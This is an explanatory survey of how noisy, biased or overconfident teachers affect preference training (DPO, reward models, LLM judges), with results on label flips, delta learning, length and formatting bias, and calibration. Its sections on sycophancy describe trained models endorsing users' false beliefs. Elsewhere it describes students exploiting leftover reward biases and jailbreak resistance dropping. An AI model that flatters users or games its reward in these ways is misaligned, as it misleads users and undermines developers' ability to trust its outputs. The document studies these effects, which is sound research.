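Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a bound for DPO and several related losses. Their setting is much simpler than open-ended writing. The model reads a prompt and prefers one of two single-token answers, each of which is right for half of the prompts.

The proof assumes that the model's embeddings of the prompts (its internal representations of them) form two clusters pointing in different directions, one for each right answer. It also assumes that flips are independent and that training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still fairly close to its starting value. The last assumption is realistic because developers usually keep preference training short.

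Intuitively, early training moves the student along the difference between the two clusters. Random flips mix some of each cluster into the other, which multiplies the length of this difference by $1-2\varepsilon$ but on average doesn't change its direction.

Under these assumptions, the student's error rate on new prompts stays, with high probability, below a very small bound that shrinks exponentially as the clusters tighten and doesn't depend on the flip rate. The guarantee does require the flip rate to be below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, and that must be wider if the clusters are loose. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of pairs must therefore grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, as in the table above. Near $\varepsilon=0.5$ the guarantee no longer applies, and the expected error rate climbs almost linearly to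 50%. Gao and colleagues' student models showed the same general pattern, with small losses at low flip rates and steep ones at high rates.

Im and Li tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on sets of statements that express a particular attitude. They compared willingness to make "acausal trades" (bargains between agents that can't communicate), where positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's embeddings, with a desire to remove safety precautions, where they were close together. Accuracy began its steady decline at a higher flip rate for acausal trades than for safety precautions.

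A single flip rate for a whole dataset can therefore obscure large differences in how much the errors matter for each topic. The student may tolerate 30% error where good and bad answers are easy to tell apart, but be harmed badly by it where the distinction is subtle. However, the experiments measured whether the model could pick the preferred response, not whether it wrote better ones.

### Teachers barely better than chance

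A teacher that is right only 60% of the time should still be useful if enough labels can compensate for a high flip rate. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, built such a teacher from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained it on 500 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It matched the human label on 57% to 62% of new pairs, while people agree with one another on only about 63% of this dataset.

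The probe then labelled 50,000 pairs for DPO. With another language model as judge, a 14-billion-parameter student trained on these labels beat its SFT version in 71% of comparisons and lost in 19%. It won 32% and lost 66% of comparisons against a student trained on all 50,000 human labels.

The researchers also found that, across five models, it would take between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to produce an equally good student. The $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule gives a similar answer. If 57% to 62% accuracy means a flip rate of 0.38 to 0.43, then 50,000 such labels are equivalent to between about 1,000 and 2,900 correct ones. The match may be partly luck, because a probe's errors aren't random flips, but it suggests that the rule gives the right order of magnitude.

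Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on some of HH-RLHF's human labels and used it to label the remaining pairs. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters scored about as well with a separate reward model when trained on these labels as when trained on the human labels for the same pairs, and sometimes better. The two groups of students were also roughly equal in GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts.

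The teacher's size made little difference. A 1.3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B or Llama 3 8B as its teacher. In some comparisons, OPT-125M outperformed GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on this dataset.

This is probably because the small teacher averages out the annotators' random mistakes. A single label may be careless, but a model fitted to thousands of labels learns mostly what they have in common. When OPT-125M disagreed with a human label, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time. But averaging doesn't remove preferences the annotators share, and a reward model trained on similar human data might not penalise them either.

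This result depended on training on human labels. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked small models to judge pairs directly, without such training, Qwen 3 0.6B was right about 50% of the time on all three datasets. That is no better than guessing, so its labels would be useless however many were collected.

A teacher's flip rate also varies from pair to pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) weights each pair by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the probability the small teacher assigns to its label being right. If the teacher is calibrated, this weight equals $1-2\varepsilon$ for that pair, so a label with a 50% chance of being right gets zero weight. With human labels for a fifth of the pairs, students trained this way outscored students trained with ordinary DPO on human labels for every pair. The researchers ran each experiment once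 and scored the students with reward models.

### Learning from a difference between weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced the teacher with a rule that always marks the larger model's answer as chosen, without reading either answer. They hypothesize that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even if it could already write a better answer than either.

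In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model roughly as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained that model and the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 64.5. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with fine-tuning and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

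A second experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a countable stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
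| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

When the student was trained to imitate answers with three headings, the number of headings it wrote fell towards three. When it was trained with DPO to prefer three headings to two, the number rose to 81, and the student turned nearly every word into a heading. The preference pairs favoured more headings but set no limit. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the number hardly changed, so the increase came from the difference between the answers and not from DPO itself.

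The researchers then tested answer pairs that differed in general quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell from 63.9 to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the predicted directions.

### Replacing GPT-4o with model size

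The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chat models. Its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool that included models with 70 billion parameters or more, then scored them with GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced GPT-4o and the large generators with two small models from the same family. The larger of the two wrote every chosen answer, and the next size down wrote every rejected one.

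| Preference data | Benchmark average of the model writing the chosen answers | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original dataset, although the model that wrote its chosen answers was no better overall than the student was at the start. The recipe also worked on another SFT model, OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 55.0 with the cheap data and 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

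To check the size rule, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset, and its labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule's labels. If GPT-4o were always right, the size rule would have a flip rate of nearly 20%, which a large dataset should be able to absorb according to the algebra. But GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

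Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Students improved as the average difference in score between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. A bigger difference presumably means fewer reversed labels as well as a clearer contrast to learn from, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Students trained on pairs from the 72B model and either the 32B or 14B model ended up worse than before training. The researchers suspect that both answers were so much better than the student's own that making the rejected one less likely suppressed good behaviour.

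### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

The same paper includes a proof for a simple classification problem. Each model is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and it labels a random point according to which side of a plane the point lies on. The smaller the angle between a model's direction and the true direction $\theta^*$, the more accurate it is. Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's label. On points where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. On average, the student moves along

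$$v=\theta_c-\theta_r$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the directions of the stronger and weaker teacher, each scaled to length one. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles with the truth. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate. It doesn't matter if the student is more accurate than both.

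The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm if it lines up with the errors the student already makes. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the cosine for the student, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets better. The second measures how much the errors overlap.

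Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs will improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000. Training still has to stop before the student moves too far along $v$ and absorbs the teachers' errors as well.

The result depends on drawing the teachers at random. Real language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, as the best judges in PRIMEAPE did. The overlap could then be large, and the proof would not guarantee that the student improves.

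### Delta learning in use

The Olmo team used the size rule for its reasoning models too, not only for the chat data described earlier. Full reasoning was available from few open models at the time, so the team couldn't assemble a varied pool for a judge to rank. According to *Olmo 3*, further fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made the student worse, but the same kind of reasoning helped when paired with much poorer reasoning from Qwen3 0.6B. After DPO, the 7B model's score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark. Its scores fell by about two points on an easier mathematics test and on a test of following precise instructions.

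AMD's developers reused this dataset for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO initially lowered accuracy below that of the SFT model. The same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary model, and the problem went away when the team switched off the mechanisms that balance work between the parts. A bad DPO result can therefore have causes other than bad labels.

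*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, with checking answers in mathematics. Unchecked pairs from a 7B and a 3B model improved an 8B student about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one wrong.

They also trained students on every combination of correct and incorrect solutions from a single model. The student scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones gave a small gain. If only correctness mattered, those labels would have a flip rate of 100% and should have made the student worse. The researchers conclude that much of what the student learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, though differences this small are weak evidence.

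### Where the size rule fails

The size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, is more accurate on tasks where a model acts as an agent than on reasoning tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the rule against known answers. Among the pairs that the known answers could separate, it was right for 85% to 89% on agent tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. These pairs were less than a quarter of the total, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. In one case, training a stronger student to prefer a 7B search model's answers over a 3B model's lowered its score by 1.3 points.

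A more basic problem is that two models differ in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this turns into a consistent signal. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold type, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't separate the answers, would identify the chosen answer with accuracy

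$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the formula gives 75%. It doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more from the same two models won't improve that figure.

In these experiments, OLMo 2 1B gained an average of 4.8 points when trained on judge-ranked answers from many models, but lost 0.1 points when the answers came from a single pair of models. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one about 82% of the time. Length can't fully explain the poor results from single pairs, because pairs from the OLMo 2 family showed no such preference and also did poorly. Using answers from nine models without a judge helped three of four students, but their results still fell well short of those from judged data.

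This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success using a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models. The two studies used different students, prompts and generators, and in Geng and colleagues' best dataset the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues didn't test their explanation by removing the stylistic differences and retraining, so it is plausible but unproven.

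Neither the flipping experiments nor delta learning shows that a consistent error is harmless. The headings experiment suggests that it can do harm, since a difference of one heading per pair was enough to transform the student's writing. Geng and colleagues' safety tests contain a less artificial example. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted, on average, 57.6% of attempts to "jailbreak" it, or trick it into answering harmful requests, while the smaller 1.5B version resisted 71.1%. The size rule therefore favoured the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks.

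The student trained on that pair had the best benchmark average in the study, but its resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the shared prompts probably account for much of the drop. The researchers suspect the rest came from pairs in which the size rule favored the worse response.

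## What happens when the teacher's errors all lean the same way?

When a teacher's errors all lean the same way, they add up instead of largely canceling out as random errors do. Suppose a teacher compares pairs of equally good answers, one formatted and one plain, and picks the formatted one 55% of the time. In 100 pairs, formatted answers win about 10 more comparisons than plain ones, a lead that chance could easily produce. In 10,000 pairs, they win about 1,000 more, roughly ten times what chance would produce. A student trained on more of these labels therefore learns the bias more reliably.

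### How a small bonus grows

A simple model of such a teacher adds a bonus $b$ to the true quality $q$ of every answer that has the feature:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b\,f(y)$$

Here $f(y)$ is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal student gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{b f(y)/\beta}$$

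If a formatted and a plain answer are equally good, the quality terms cancel, and the student's odds of writing the formatted one are the reference odds times $e^{b/\beta}$.

Under Bradley–Terry, a teacher that picks the formatted answer 55% of the time gives formatting a reward bonus of $b=\log(0.55/0.45)\approx 0.20$. With $\beta=0.1$, this bonus multiplies the student's odds of formatting an answer by about 7.4. For a student that formatted 30% of its answers before training, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.2, so it formats 76% of its answers after training.

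| Teacher picks the formatted answer | Bonus $b$ | Student formats, with $\beta=0.5$ | Student formats, with $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 33% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 39% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 49% | 96% |

The bonus can also hide lower quality. A formatted answer that is 0.2 points worse than a plain one gets the same reward, so training doesn't steer the student away from it.

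These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, that formatted and plain answers are equally good, and that the SFT model formats 30% of its answers to every prompt. If it instead always formatted its answers to 30% of prompts and never formatted the rest, the bonus would change nothing, because multiplying zero by 7.4 gives zero.

Training usually stops before it reaches that optimum, but the bias can still grow more than the formula predicts. The bonus may be larger on the student's new answers than on the labelled ones, and a behaviour rewarded on some prompts may spread to others.

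Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, derived the same factor and tested DPO on a bias whose size they chose. They ended each UltraFeedback answer with a signature whose first name suggested a black or white woman or man. Sixty simulated annotators then compared the answers, giving those signed with women's names an average bonus of about 1.0, enough to win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. A 0.5-billion-parameter student signed as a woman 50% of the time before DPO and 96% afterwards. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figure rose from 47% to 97%. The researchers read these figures directly from the students' probabilities, so no judge's bias could affect them.

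The labels alone can't show that a teacher is wrong to favour a feature. Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators who all favour a feature equally produce the same pattern of labels as unbiased annotators would if the feature really improved the answers.

### Bold type and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a formatting bias from the labels to a reward model and then to students. They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and removed those containing the format under test. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had bold type or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

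Each reward model was tested on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format. Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the answer with bold type higher in 57.5% of pairs and the answer with a list higher in 51%. Adding 0.7% bold pairs to the training data raised the figure for bold type to 88%, and adding 0.7% list pairs raised the figure for lists to 77.5%. The filtered data contained no examples that contradicted the added pairs, which probably made the bias easier to introduce than it would be in ordinary data.

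The researchers then trained students with a reward model whose data included 0.7% of bold pairs and 1.4% of list pairs, and counted how often each format appeared:

| Student | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO on one fixed set of pairs | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds, with new answers each time | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

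Training in rounds increased the use of bold type much more than training once on the same number of prompts. The SFT model used bold in fewer than one answer in 250, so the first set of pairs could contain few examples of it. Each round made bold answers more common, so the reward model had more of them to favour in the next round.

The planted pairs don't account for the whole increase. When Zhang and colleagues trained a different student using the reward model without any planted pairs, both formats still became more common.

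The students also appeared to improve. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate of the student trained in three rounds rose from 10% to 33%. But GPT-4 also favours bold type, which the correction doesn't cover, so some of the gain may come from the formatting.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the same growth in bias between ordinary labels and reward models, but did not train students. They examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used technical jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the example above.

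They then rewrote answers to add jargon while changing as little else as possible, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of these pairs. The labels favored lists more strongly than jargon, at 65.5%, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. So a strong lean in the labels is not always an error, and even a slight lean can lead to a reward model that often disagrees with people.

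### Length

A slight preference for longer answers in the training data can make a student's answers much longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the other set, which contained Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the students' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ made them even longer, as the formula predicts.

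Park and colleagues traced the problem to DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained students wrote. Testing the reward only on the original data would have missed most of the bias.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 favoured the longer answers in HH-RLHF even more than the human labellers did.

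The size of a bias in the labels doesn't by itself predict how much the student changes. Ferrara and colleagues also trained students on MultiPref, a set of human comparisons in which longer answers beat shorter ones about 73% of the time, and answers with Markdown beat those without it about as often. After DPO, the smaller student's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The researchers don't establish why length changed so much more than Markdown use.

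Reinforcement learning against a reward model can produce similar growth in answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward that discouraged needless length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for that improvement.

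### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. A bonus for agreement rewards opposite claims when users hold opposite views, so a dataset can be politically balanced and still teach sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the researchers who did that analysis also measured sycophancy in a 52-billion-parameter assistant during reinforcement learning against a reward model trained partly on those preferences. The assistant became more likely to change its answers to suit the user's beliefs and to match its feedback on a piece of writing to the user's opinion of it. It showed no clear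 trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this should happen. On a given prompt, the ideal student agrees with a false belief more often than the reference model does if, and only if,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

Both averages are over the reference model's answers. When $\beta$ is large, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. A few very persuasive sycophantic answers can then increase sycophancy even if the reward model prefers corrections on average.

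To see how often rewards favor agreeing with a user's error, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Selecting answers this way resembles training but doesn't change the student. For evidence from training, they compared an SFT model with its PPO-trained version, which was more sycophantic.

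In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language models acting as judges preferred the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This gives reason to doubt Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that AI feedback could avoid inheriting human annotators' biases.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a biased reward that affected ChatGPT's word choice. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4, mostly in metaphors.

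OpenAI's investigators found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality the company had trained its models to adopt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response as it did elsewhere.

The investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

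The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. In the formula for the ideal student, a bonus on some prompts has no effect on the rest, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt.

Reusing the models' outputs as training data could then spread the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also mentioned suspiciously often. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the later increase came from this reuse and how much from the original reward.

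OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used those words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never offered the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding agent.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a language model acting as judge, a reward model trained on human preferences or some other method, so the case is evidence about biased rewards in general, not AI feedback specifically.

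### Correcting for a known bias

If developers know which feature the teacher favours, they can give it a separate term in the loss. For DPO, the penalty for each pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\hat b\,(f_w-f_l)\big)$$

where $\hat b$ is an estimate of the bonus, and $f_w$ and $f_l$ record the feature in the chosen and rejected answers. When only the chosen answer has the feature, the extra term accounts for part of its win, so the pair changes the student less. When an answer wins despite lacking the feature, the pair changes the student more. Developers discard the term after training.

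Park and colleagues used length as the feature and set $\hat b$ by hand. Their students' answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. Raising $\beta$ made ordinary DPO students' answers equally short by keeping those students closer to the SFT model, but GPT-4 preferred the answers from Park and colleagues' students. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates the probability of long answers, and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter.

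Choosing $\hat b$ is difficult. When Ferrara and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' method to MultiPref, it removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO added, but the implicit reward then leaned towards shorter answers. A stronger setting from Park and colleagues' work cut the smaller student's answers to an average of 138 tokens, but the share of answers containing Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

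Ferrara and colleagues' own method, which learns $\hat b$ during training, removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the added length on MultiPref. No one knows how much of people's preference for longer answers in MultiPref is bias, so removing half may be too much or too little. By default, the method also keeps the SFT model's rate of using the feature, including any bias that model already had.

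The correction covers only the features that developers name. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just one of the two biases in their signatures, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in the student.

Other methods correct the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one with separate outputs for quality and format, then used only the quality output. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 54.5% in one model and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% in another, with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting every pair that contained either format reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%.

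Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose by about four percentage points for lists and flattery. The original reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep the ideal student from becoming more sycophantic than the reference model. In the simple model above, the penalty equals the bonus $b$ when the answers are equally good. They did not test the penalty in training. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a student could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

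### Side effects of a correction

A correction can look complete on existing answers and still fail during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a reward for mathematics that favoured short answers. The student's answers became 35% shorter without a correction and 34% longer with the full correction, while partial corrections fell in between. The length changed because the student exploited whatever length bias remained in the reward.

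In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias can push a student towards another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the student's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained the model without the penalty.

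The researchers argue that reward models already tend to favour confident answers, and that a length penalty adds to the pressure to sound sure because admitting uncertainty takes words. The experiment can't rule out that the pressure to be brief caused the accuracy loss directly. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so the student had not simply lost its knowledge.

Some links between features are less obvious. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In their GRPO experiment, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

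They also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of existing answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the true quality of those answers is known, because the outcome depends on what the student writes after training. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

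## What does an overconfident teacher do to the student?

A teacher can pick the better answer as often as any other and still mislead the student, if it reports more certainty than its record justifies. The usual measure of this fault is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group a judge's verdicts by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighting each group by its size:

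$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_i-\text{confidence}_i\big|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of verdicts in group $i$ and $N$ is the total. An invented judge might produce these 100 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 19 points |

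The calibration error is $0.2\times 0+0.3\times 10+0.5\times 19=12.5$ percentage points. A low error doesn't by itself make the confidence useful. This judge is right 71% of the time overall, so if it reported 71% confidence in every verdict, its error would be zero, but nobody could tell which verdicts to trust.

### How overconfident are judges?

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 usually stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, but their accuracy on those pairs was well below that.

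| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error (stated confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 points |

The researchers also measured confidence in two other ways. They asked each judge the same question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common verdict, and they read the probabilities the judge assigned to the letters "A" and "B". GPT-4o's error was 47.1 points with repeated questions and 45.1 with token probabilities, so neither method improved on asking the judge how confident it was.

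Six of the 14 judges scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Either the pairs mislead these judges, or the scoring counts ties and unusable replies as errors, in which case the weakest judges' calibration errors are partly an artefact of the scoring. JudgeBench is also hard by design, so judges are probably less overconfident on ordinary pairs.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found smaller errors with GPT-5 as the judge on pairs of ordinary chat answers. When GPT-5 was asked for the probability that one answer was better, its stated probability was off by 12 points on average, while its token probabilities were off by 27. Token probabilities were less reliable than stated ones for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both *Constitutional AI* and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* took their AI feedback labels from token probabilities.

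A judge's scores can also hide real differences between answers. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers. That doesn't help preference training, which depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with the highest GPT-5 score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved.

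Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, having GPT-5 compare the two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The test included 500 easy pairs, which inflated the result. But even where the separate scores had tied and the reference had a preference, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time.

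### Does a calibration fix carry over to another task?

Developers can correct a judge's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each stated probability by a constant $T$ fitted to examples with known answers. With $T=4.2$, a stated 99% becomes 75% and a stated 90% becomes 63%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. On eight tasks, including mathematics, code and summarisation, thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct. In the main experiment, which used eight small judges, temperature scaling fitted on another task made the probabilities worse in 13% of cases. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, made them worse in 34%. Fitting the temperature to 16 labelled examples from the new task reduced the rate for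 temperature scaling from 13% to 9%.

For four larger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of cases, probably because their original probabilities needed less correction.

Checking that answers are correct equally often on both tasks does not ensure that a judge calibrated on one is calibrated on the other. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a judge that assigns half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. On one task those probabilities are exactly right, while on another the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. Half the answers are correct on both tasks, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 50 points on the second.

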